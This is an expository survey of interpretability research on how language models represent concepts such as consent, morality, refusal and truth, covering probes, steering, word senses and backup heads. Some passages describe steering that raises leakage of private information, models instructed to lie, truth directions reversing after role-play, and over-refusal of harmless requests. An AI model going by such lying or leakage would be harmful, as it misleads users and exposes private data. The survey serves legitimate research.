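A linear probe always produces one direction, its vector of weights, whatever form the concept takes in the model. If the probe succeeds, that direction separates the labelled passages it was tested on, but it may fail on other passages, and other directions may work as well. The model also may not use what the probe measures as a single unit.

A probe can be accurate by detecting vocabulary alone. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes probes for four concepts in Llama-3-8B. The probe for ambition reached 87% accuracy on the average of a passage's token vectors, before any layer had mixed in context. Randomising the labels cut accuracy to about 50%, so the probe was detecting a real difference between passages, but at that stage it can only have been a difference in which words were present. A consent probe with the same accuracy might have learned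 that "agreed" and "signed" are common in consent passages. Comparing layers raises a related problem, described in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026): a probe may do best at the layer where the wording of the two sets of text differs most, rather than where the model stores the concept.

The closest measurement to consent concerns privacy. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) starts from a theory that whether sharing personal information is acceptable depends mainly on the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing, such as whether the person gave permission. The researchers gave four models 500 matched pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression either with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party.

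Wang, Xiong and Shu used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which activations differed within pairs. On a separate benchmark, the top direction alone had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, while the top three together reached 0.77. They conclude that models encode privacy norms linearly but not as a single direction. However, a linear probe, which reads a single direction, reached up to 0.84 on the same benchmark after being trained on their scenarios. By their description, they also subtracted the average difference between the pairs before looking for the main directions, which removes the shift that a difference of means captures. The result shows that the direction in which pairs vary most is a poor guide to privacy, but it leaves open whether a better single direction exists.

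Their test for simpler parts is more informative. They varied one of three fields (information type, recipient or terms of sharing) over five values while holding the other two fixed, and for each field found the four-dimensional subspace that best distinguished its values. Each subspace identified its own field's values almost perfectly but did no better than chance (20%) on the other two fields. This is the result expected from a combination of simpler features. But the values came from fixed templates, so the subspaces may partly reflect which phrase the template contained, such as "a journalist" or "a stranger".

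Adding several fixed vectors to an activation is the same as adding one vector, their sum, so successful steering along several directions at once does not by itself show that a concept has more than one direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along any one of the three parameters raised the share of responses that leaked private information from 24.1% to between 53% and 63%, while steering along all three at once lowered it to 2.6%. The sum of the three vectors was therefore a better single direction for steering than any of them separately.

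### Moral foundations

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. These categories can be used to test whether a model has one direction for morality or several. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of the six foundations on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, using 40 pairs of sentences for each. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length and topic.

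All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, but the test set had very few sentences. With 64 training sentences and 2,048 dimensions, many different directions would fit the training data perfectly. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also retrained each probe on resampled data and relied on the layers where the probe's direction stayed fairly stable.

In those layers, the average cosine between two foundations' directions was 0.23 to 0.27. A single detector of moral content would give a cosine near 1, and unrelated directions would give about 0. Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral control concepts, such as tense and topic, and their average cosine was 0.013. One shared direction accounts for about 38% of the variance among the six foundations. It may not be specifically moral, because sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also emotional, and none of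 the control concepts isolated emotion.

The measured overlap between the directions depends on the method used to find them. The average cosine was 0.41 for difference-of-means directions and 0.22 for probes. Two researchers using the same model and sentences could therefore disagree about how similar the directions for "harm" and "fairness" are.

Reblitz-Richardson then asked whether the direction for a moral dilemma is made from the directions for the values in conflict. In one scenario, which set care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. For each of the 15 pairs of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish 20 such scenarios from neutral text. On average, 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by its two foundations' directions, compared with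 4% for planes spanned by those of uninvolved foundations. Reblitz-Richardson takes the remaining 88% to be structure specific to the conflict, but some of it is probably noise, since each dilemma probe had more than 2,000 weights and only 16 training pairs.

Some directions that separate a clean set of scenarios barely separate natural text. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for five moral foundations in 14 models by comparing about 200 scenarios per foundation with breaches of ordinary social convention. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In the seven models without instruction training, the directions for all 35 combinations of model and foundation separated the posts better than chance, but the weakest had an AUROC only just above 0.55, even at its best layer.

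Yu and colleagues also looked for the SAE latents closest to each foundation's direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the latents for care fell into separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. This is consistent with care being a combination of simpler features, although an SAE tends to produce narrow latents whether or not the model has a broader feature.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also defines a moral subspace directly, using one difference-of-means direction from each of three datasets in OLMo-3-7B: short stories about moral choices, fables, and everyday moral judgments. The cosine with the direction from all the data pooled was 0.53 for fables and 0.36 for everyday judgments. The three directions were distinct enough to span a three-dimensional subspace. If there were one direction for moral content, the three datasets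 should have converged on it.

The same work also shows a problem with a more obvious method, which is to keep enough dimensions to cover 90% of the variance in the differences between moral and neutral passages. That took 385 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Directions for refusal and for the speaker's persona, as well as random directions, all had 0.7 to 0.8 of their length inside this subspace, so in Reblitz-Richardson's words it "discriminates nothing". A direction drawn uniformly from the whole space would have only about 0.31 of its length there, so the random directions in the test were presumably drawn to match the variance of the activations. A large subspace that contains a direction for consent may therefore also contain almost everything else the model often represents.

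### Self-harm and refusal

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) compared probes with difference-of-means directions in four small chat models, using posts about self-harm and control posts from two datasets. For each difference-of-means direction, it reported Cohen's d, the gap between the two sets' average scores divided by the typical spread within a set. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, d determines the AUROC. The last column shows this implied AUROC for the larger dataset.

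| Model | AUROC of the probe | Cohen's d of the difference of means | AUROC that d implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.95 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.97 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.97 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

In the first three models, the difference of means does nearly as well as a probe that can use every dimension. In Gemma it does much worse, and the same gap appears in the other dataset. The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means, because it appears to be scored on the same posts that define it.

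Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma spreads the self-harm signal over many dimensions. Another possibility, as in the paperwork example, is that Gemma's activations vary a great deal along the line between the two averages for reasons unrelated to self-harm, and the probe corrects for this. Either could result in a good probe and a low d.

The direction also changed with depth. Difference-of-means directions from neighbouring layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, but those from the first and last thirds of the network had only 0.14 to 0.38. A "self-harm direction" found at one layer therefore does not apply to the whole model.

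Researchers have often described refusal, which is a behaviour rather than a value word, as a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) separated 11 kinds of refusal and related responses, including declining to help with crime, declining to give professional advice, asking for missing information, and wrongly turning down harmless requests. For each kind, they averaged the activations on at least 32 prompts that called for that response and subtracted the average on harmless prompts.

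In Gemma-2-9B-it, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions fell into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. At the token just before the model's reply, Joad and colleagues also found a core of SAE latents shared by many kinds of refusal, along with more specialised ones.

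A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions can arise even if the two kinds of refusal are unrelated, because ten of the 11 directions came from subtracting the same set of harmless prompts. Suppose the averages for two unrelated kinds of refusal and the average for the harmless prompts are equally far from one another. They form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions from the harmless average are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of exactly 0.5. Reblitz-Richardson observed this effect with six unrelated non-moral concepts, which had an average cosine of 0.53 when their probes all used the same set of neutral sentences.

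The refusal cosines are therefore good evidence against a single direction, which would make them close to 1, but weak evidence for a shared core. The clusters are more informative, because using the same harmless prompts in every comparison would not by itself make safety refusals more similar to one another than to requests for clarification. A study of medical, sexual and legal consent would need a separate set of matched passages for each, because reusing one set could create the appearance of a common core.

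### Conceptors and regions

A conceptor represents a concept as a graded set of directions instead of one vector or a subspace with sharp edges. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, compute it from $R$, the covariance matrix of the activations on a set of example passages:

$$C = R\,(R + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Along each main axis of the examples, $C$ multiplies the activation by a gain of $r/(r+\lambda)$, where $r$ is the variance on that axis. With $\lambda = 1$, an axis with variance 9 has a gain of 0.9, and an axis with variance 0.25 has a gain of 0.2. The average gain over all dimensions, called the quota, measures how much of the space the conceptor keeps. A conceptor doesn't give an exact count of the directions that belong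 to a concept, and a smaller $\lambda$ raises the gains, so the conceptor keeps more of the space.

If the examples come in two opposed sets, such as consent given and consent refused, with shares $p$ and $q$ of the total, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$R = R_w + p\,q\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

The first part, $R_w$, is the average spread within each set, and the second is the difference of means $\delta$. A conceptor fitted only to the two averages would keep only the line between them. The spread within the sets adds more directions. These could capture how one refusal differs from another, or only differences in topic and wording.

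Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested whether the extra directions are useful for sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression in five models. They fitted conceptors to some topics and measured how much of the difference of means for a new topic lay within the top 20 directions. The share was 43% to 96% for sentiment, 30% to 92% for depression and 30% to 74% for political stance. At the final layer, the 20 directions covered 14.5 to 56.2 percentage points more than the single difference-of-means direction from the topics used for fitting. Twenty directions tend to cover more than one direction does, but in a separate control for sentiment and political leaning, directions from sentences that expressed the concept also did better than directions from neutral sentences on the same topics.

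Despite their names, the AND, OR and NOT operations for conceptors don't suit the rule for consent by proxy, because they combine directions rather than conditions. For subspaces with sharp edges, AND keeps only the directions they share. If competence and agreement are perpendicular directions, they share none, so "competence AND agreement" contains no directions, even though many patients are competent and agree.

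Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000 to 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten directions of variation, rather than looking for directions that apply everywhere. Broad concepts such as emotions covered several neighbouring regions. Consent by proxy would fit this description, with one region for patients who agree and another for proxies who agree, and no single direction would have to separate both from everything else. The size of the regions depends on the researcher's settings and on the model. As the number of regions grew, those in Gemma narrowed towards single words, while most of those in Llama still covered broad themes at 32,000.

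## Does a word like "consent" keep one representation across senses, layers and conversations?

Researchers fit a direction for "consent" to particular passages at a particular layer. A direction fitted to hospital records may fail on contracts, at later layers or ten turns into a conversation. If it does, the model could have several counterparts for the word, or one counterpart whose form varies across these settings. Linguists face a similar choice when they decide whether a word has several meanings or one meaning that varies with context.

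### Three kinds of variation in meaning

A word is ambiguous if it has unrelated meanings, as "bank" does for a lender and the edge of a river. It is polysemous if its meanings are different but related, as with "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. It is context-dependent if it has one meaning whose standard shifts with context. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) gives the example that a small elephant is not a small animal, but a large mouse is. A single meaning of "small", roughly "below the usual size for this kind of thing", explains both cases, because the noun determines the kind.

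The rules for valid consent differ between countries, but typical ones show how far the standard can shift:

- Consent to an operation is valid if the patient is able to decide, knows the main risks and agrees freely.
- Consent to sex is valid only while it lasts, so a person can withdraw it at any moment, whatever they said or signed earlier.
- Consent to a contract usually takes only a signature, even from someone who never read the terms.
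- Consent to the use of personal data, under the European Union's data protection law, requires an informed and specific choice and a clear act, so a box that the website ticked in advance does not count.

The senses of "consent" are related, unlike those of "bank". Medical, sexual and data-protection consent seem to be one sense used in different contexts, because in each a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them, and only the requirements differ. Contractual consent is closer to polysemy, where a word has distinct but related senses, because it also binds the signer, who normally can't cancel just by changing their mind. The sense in "by common consent", meaning general agreement, is even further from permission.

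Someone who signs a document without learning what it says has usually consented to a contract but not to surgery. A variable for signing would be high in both cases, while a variable for valid consent would be high only for the contract. Pairs of cases like this can show whether a model applies the standard that fits the setting.

### How attention gives one word many vectors

Older language systems stored one vector per word, so "bank" had the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019) describes the change to a separate vector for each occurrence, which needs to capture only what the word means in that context.

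In a modern language model, "consent" still enters with the same vector every time, apart from any information about its position. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens. If $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$, one attention step updates token $q$ to

$$x_q' = x_q + \sum_{j \le q} a_{qj}\,V x_j, \qquad a_{qj} = \frac{e^{s_{qj}}}{\sum_{i \le q} e^{s_{qi}}}, \qquad s_{qj} = (Q x_q)\cdot(K x_j)$$

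Training sets the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The score $s_{qj}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $q$, and the weights $a_{qj}$ are positive and add up to 1. Real models run many of these steps in parallel in each layer, with some extra scaling.

Suppose "consent" starts as (1, 0, 0), and the value matrix $V$ maps "patient" to (0, 2, 0) and "cookie" to (0, 0, 2). If attention from "consent" puts a weight of 0.8 on "patient" and the other tokens add nothing, the vector for "consent" becomes (1, 1.6, 0). With "cookie" in place of "patient", it becomes (1, 0, 1.6). The two vectors share their first number, which identifies the word, but their cosine similarity is only 0.28.

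Models that write text from left to right compute the activation at each token from that token and the ones before it. The activation at "consent" is therefore identical in "She gave her consent to the operation" and "She gave her consent to the merger". The activations first differ at "operation" and "merger", so a researcher who reads them only at "consent" will miss the difference in sense.

### Do models separate a word's senses?

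Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested whether similar activity in a model's individual units, called neurons, reflects a shared word or a shared meaning. They compared sentences that used the same word in different senses with sentences that used different words for the same meaning, covering 407 words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, sharing a word made the activity more similar than sharing a meaning did. In GPT-2, the excess due to the word fell over the model's layers from 74% to 29% of the full range of similarity.

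They then examined SAEs, calling a latent sense-blind if its average activity in two senses of a word differed by less than half of the typical spread. In a GPT-2 SAE with about 32,000 latents, 18% to 32% of the active latents at each layer were sense-blind. An SAE with four times as many latents gave nearly the same result.

One of these latents responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "win". Ait Hou and Hwa see it as a detector of word forms, but it fired on 47.5% of all inputs, far too often to identify any particular word. The sense-blind group probably mixes detectors of particular words with latents that respond to many unrelated inputs. Either way, a latent that is active for both medical and contractual "consent" is weak evidence of a shared concept.

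Fewer than 1% of neurons strongly distinguished two senses of a word, but probes that read only such neurons identified the sense 91% of the time. Accuracy was 69% for probes on the same number of random neurons and 42% for probes on neurons that did not distinguish the senses.

Sense information can also become harder to see in later layers. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the distance between a word's activations in two senses as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The table gives this distance for words with unrelated meanings, as a mean for GPT-2 and a median for the other two models.

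| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Across the layers, the activations move apart and then partly come back together, while the next-token predictions computed from them keep moving apart. This is possible because the output may depend heavily on a small part of the activation, just as two latents with nearly the same direction can have opposite effects. Comparing late-layer activations for two kinds of consent could therefore make them look more alike than the model's behaviour suggests.

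The gap in predictions is wide partly because Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose predictions differed clearly. They also took the activation from a sentence using one sense and put it into the sentence using the other. After swaps in the late layers, 93% to 97% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the activation came from. Some of this match is guaranteed, because the model computes its prediction from the last layer's activation. The 56% to 79% match after swaps in the middle layers is better evidence that the activation carries the sense.

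Related meanings, such as the two for "mouse", followed the same pattern as unrelated ones, so the models' geometry barely reflected the distinction linguists draw between polysemy and ambiguity. But medical and sexual consent are much closer in meaning than the two senses of "mouse", so models may separate them less.

At the output, the senses have to share a vector. A model has only one output vector $u_t$ for the token "bug", and uses it to score the word in sentences about insects and about software. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, trained an SAE on these output vectors to split each into parts. If $\mu$ is the average output vector, the score of token $t$ is then approximately

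$$x \cdot u_t \approx x \cdot \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\,(x \cdot d_i)$$

The amounts $z_{t,i}$ are fixed for each word, but $x \cdot d_i$ depends on the activation, so different parts of the same vector matter in different contexts. For each sense of a word, He and colleagues picked the eight parts that best distinguished it in labelled examples, then assigned each new passage to the sense whose eight parts contributed most. The assignments were correct 80% to 92% of the time in three models, compared with about 41% when they shuffled the training labels.

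One stored vector can therefore serve several senses. The particular parts an SAE finds are less certain, because they vary with its size and random seed, as ordinary latents do. Researchers can also choose the number of senses. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, added a fixed number of sense vectors per token to a frozen model. For "article", different vectors corresponded to published writing, news, law and topics of discussion. Their training penalised overlap between a token's sense vectors, so it would push the vectors for "consent" apart even if the original model did not distinguish its uses.

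### Smolensky's coffee

Researchers debated similar questions in the 1980s. At a 1984 meeting, Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of neural networks as models of thought, suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee.

Smolensky (1988) imagined a network whose units stand for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor", "upright container with a handle" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". Subtracting an empty cup from a cup of coffee removes the container but leaves the brown liquid touching porcelain, so the result is coffee as it occurs in a cup. Starting with a can, a tree or a man with coffee gives a different result each time, and coffee on a tree presumably involves no hot liquid.

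On the classical view that Smolensky opposed, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs, and context is only a matter of which other symbols surround it. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* describes this view, on which complex mental symbols literally contain simpler ones and the content of the whole depends on the contents of its parts. In Smolensky's account, context changes the symbol's internal structure. The vectors for coffee in different contexts have only a family resemblance, but he argued that they overlap enough to function almost as an identical symbol would.

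The difference-of-means direction is Pylyshyn's subtraction, averaged over many passages. For hospital records, subtracting the passages without consent from those with it leaves signatures and explanations of risk. For scenes between partners, it leaves words and gestures. Suppose the direction from each of three settings is the sum of a shared direction $p$ and a direction specific to that setting, where $p$ and the three specific directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The directions from any two settings then have a cosine of 0.5. The average of all three has a cosine of 0.87 with $p$, compared with 0.71 for each setting alone.

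Averaging over settings therefore brings out what they share, but if every passage contains the word "consent", that may be only the word itself. The average also needn't match how the model represents consent in any particular passage. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* likewise argues that a word's context-free meaning is an abstraction over its uses, since every use has some context.

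SAE latents can depend on context in a similar way. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a latent whose label mentions drinks, "particularly wine and coffee". It generally fires after "cup of" or "drank", but not on "coffee" alone.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction can also stop matching its label within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They then trained a probe on the activation at the answer to distinguish true answers from false ones. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin is

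$$\sum_q \left[\phi(q, a^{+}) - \phi(q, a^{-})\right]$$

where $a^{+}$ is the true answer and $a^{-}$ the false one. A positive margin means that true answers generally score higher.

In the simplest test, the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed. The margin became negative, so false answers scored as true. A probe for ethics, trained in the same way on questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Both results held in Qwen3 14B.

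The model's own answers had also changed, and its accuracy on general questions had fallen from 99% to 12%. The probe may therefore have learned to detect the answer the assistant is supposed to give, which is normally also the true one. A probe for consent could likewise learn to detect signed forms, because the two usually occur together.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to pick out true answers with or without the instruction. They then replayed two prewritten conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

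The margin stayed positive for general science questions in both conversations but became negative for questions about each conversation's own topic. The model's accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions and from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions.

The reversal depended on the role the model was playing. In a scripted debate about whether models are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories had much weaker effects. Adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers about chakras moved the margin part of the way back. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker change, and the 4-billion version showed little.

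The probe's direction still sorted the general questions correctly at the same point in the conversation, so its meaning can't simply have reversed. A better explanation is that it tracks what is true according to the current role, and the role's claims about chakras are false. The direction would then have a stable meaning other than factuality. A direction for consent could work the same way in a story whose characters treat silence as agreement.

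The effect of steering can also reverse. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction to predict, from activations just before the answer, whether the correct answer was "yes". Adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" to the chakra questions after the chakra conversation. The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation.

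These experiments covered only a few conversations. The direction used for steering was not the one whose margin reversed, and the researchers tested ethics only in opposite-day conversations. Still, a direction that makes a model more careful about consent in short tests could make it less careful after a long role-play, and the short tests would not reveal this.

### Rotation across layers

Yang, Chan and colleagues (*Representations in Motion*, 2026) looked for a similar reversal between layers. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they computed a difference-of-means direction between true and false statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. They compared the two instructions at the same layer, whereas in the self-harm study the directions changed with depth.

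The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. They began to separate around layer 9, became perpendicular, and were almost opposite by the late layers. The pattern held across many wordings and also appeared when the model was told to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The direction separating left from right rotated in the same way when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint.

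Yang and colleagues describe this as the model transforming a representation to suit the task. But two fixed directions could produce the same result. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 if the model is about to answer "true" and −1 if it is about to answer "false". Suppose a layer adds $\alpha t\,a + \beta s\,b$ to the activation, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. An honest answer has $s = t$, so the direction between true and false statements is $\alpha a + \beta b$. A lie has $s = -t$, which gives $\alpha a - \beta b$. The cosine between them is

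$$\frac{\alpha^2 - \beta^2}{\alpha^2 + \beta^2}$$

The cosine is 1 if the early layers represent only the facts ($\beta = 0$), 0 when the facts and the planned answer are equally strong, and −1 when only the planned answer is left. The measured direction rotates even though $a$ and $b$ stay fixed.

Lampinen and colleagues retrained a probe and found a direction in Gemma that separated true from false answers with or without the opposite-day instruction, which gives this explanation some support. Running the same check at every layer of Llama would show whether Llama also has a fixed direction for truth.

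In honest runs, Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that carry out attention steps, with their average outputs from runs with the instruction to lie. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the change in the answers, and replacing more of the influential heads increased both this change and the rotation. Replacing random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the false answers share a cause, not that the rotation produces the answers. Heads that write the planned answer into the activation would cause both.

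### One context-sensitive concept or several?

The argument that a model has several concepts of consent is that a variable found in one setting can be wrong in another. Different kinds of consent require different things, and training rewards a model for handling each correctly, whether or not it uses the same mechanism for them. Much of the apparent overlap between them could come from the shared word. If the same intervention has opposite effects in two contexts, it is hard to say that it changes the same concept in both.

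"Consent" could have one meaning with a standard that varies by context, as "small" does. A model could represent whether someone agreed in the way the setting requires, and infer that requirement from the context. Its vectors for "consent" would differ between hospitals and contracts, as Smolensky's vectors for coffee differ across contexts, but later layers would use the part they share. This would also explain how a model could apply "consent" to a new case, such as copying someone's voice, without learning a new sense of the word.

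Any set of concepts can be combined into a single context-sensitive concept. For example, the rule "use this direction for hospitals and that one for contracts" counts as one internal variable. The claim that there is one concept therefore has content only if the rule also works in settings that weren't used to construct it.

A researcher could fit a rule to medical, sexual and contractual cases, then test it unchanged on data protection passages that never contain the word "consent". If the rule correctly treated a pre-ticked box as invalid consent, that would favour a single concept whose standard for validity depends on the context. If it detected agreement but treated the pre-ticked box as valid, the settings would share a representation of agreement, and the model would represent their standards for valid consent separately, if at all.

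## Can a concept have one location when the network keeps backups?

Even if a model applies one concept of consent in every setting, researchers would still want to know which part of the network holds it. A common method is to remove components one at a time and see what changes, but this can miss a concept that the model relies on.

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each output 1 if a hospital record describes consent and 0 if it doesn't. A later layer treats the operation as consented to if at least one of them outputs 1. Removing either head alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. Removing both makes the model flag every operation as lacking consent. A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

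The reverse experiment finds both heads. The researcher starts with a record that doesn't describe consent, so both heads output 0, and replaces one head's output with the output it would have on a record that does describe consent. The later layer then treats the operation as consented to, whichever head the researcher picks.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares this OR combination with an AND combination, in which the later layer needs both heads, and a sum, in which each head adds its own share.

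| How the later layer combines A and B | Both at 1 | One removed | Both removed | Both at 0, then one set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: min(1, A + B) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: ReLU(A + B − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum: A + B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing one head at a time misses the OR, activating one at a time misses the AND, and either test finds the sum.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task, and most methods for finding one rely on removal. They also look for a small circuit, so they keep one of A and B and discard the other. The choice can depend on the order of the search or on a random starting point. When Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits of 1,000 connections, the circuits found by removal alone varied between random seeds by 4 to 108 more connections than those found by removal and activation together, depending on the method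 and task.

Removing each combination of heads in turn would expose any backup, but there are too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 5%, because other heads took over.

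Wang and colleagues examined what eight of these backup heads did before the removal. Four behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, one copied the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses, so the backups were not simply spare copies. Chen and colleagues later found that, in this circuit, the components in an OR combination almost always had the same function, while those in an AND combination usually had different functions.

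Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, but this only partly compensated for the change.

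In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of one type of prompt. Later parts of the network often made up for some of the loss, but how much varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Before scoring the possible next tokens, a language model divides the final activation by a number $S$ that grows with the activation's size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so $S$ falls to some $S'$ and every remaining contribution counts for more. If the correct token had score $L$, and the head itself had added $D$ to it, the score changes by

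$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)L - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

With $L = 10$, $D = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$. The head added 0.5, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.31, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of the repair.

### Searching for backups after removing the main heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups by measuring each component twice. They ablate it in the normal model, then ablate it again after removing a set $M$ of components already known to do the job. The score of a component $u$ is the growth in its effect:

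$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid M \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid M \text{ present})$$

Here $E$ is the size of the change in the model's predicted probabilities, in either direction. In the OR example, with A as the known head, ablating B has no effect while A is present and a large effect once A is gone, so B gets a high score. A head unrelated to consent has no effect either time and scores zero. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can be indistinguishable in the normal model, even given each one's activation, its ablation effect and the output's sensitivity to small changes in it.

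They tested the method on the eight backups in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as $M$. Conditional co-ablation separated the backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary ablation and 0.67 for the best of the other methods that used only the normal model. Its ranking still had false alarms near the top, because only eight of the 141 candidates were backups. Its average precision, which penalises such false alarms, was 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the best method that used only the normal model.

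Two checks suggest that the method finds backups for the name movers in particular. Gong and colleagues repeated it with 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the AUROC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. They also held the final rescaling fixed, which raised the AUROC to 0.98, so rescaling didn't produce the result.

They then removed the name movers and froze the documented backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups could not compensate. Removing the name movers alone had reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, measured as a difference in scores, only from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the backups as well reduced it by a further 0.57. This means the backups had changed their outputs when the name movers were removed. In the OR example, freezing B would make no difference, because B outputs 1 all along and only its importance changes.

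Conditional co-ablation starts from a known set of main components, and nobody has published one for consent. It is also less reliable outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, its ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Backup or counterweight?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a different explanation of apparent repair. A later component, which they call a counterweight, may always counteract the main one, even in the undamaged model. When researchers remove the main component, the counterweight no longer has an effect to counteract, so the output partly recovers. Previous research had found an example in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, a head that lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict.

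Removing the main signal completely doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a backup. In the made-up example below, the counterweight subtracts half of the main signal, while the backup adds nothing until the main signal drops below half strength.

| Strength of the main signal | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the counterweight | −0.50 | −0.375 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
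| Contribution of the backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both contributions rise by 0.50 between the normal model and complete removal, so only the steps in between show that one rises steadily and the other switches on.

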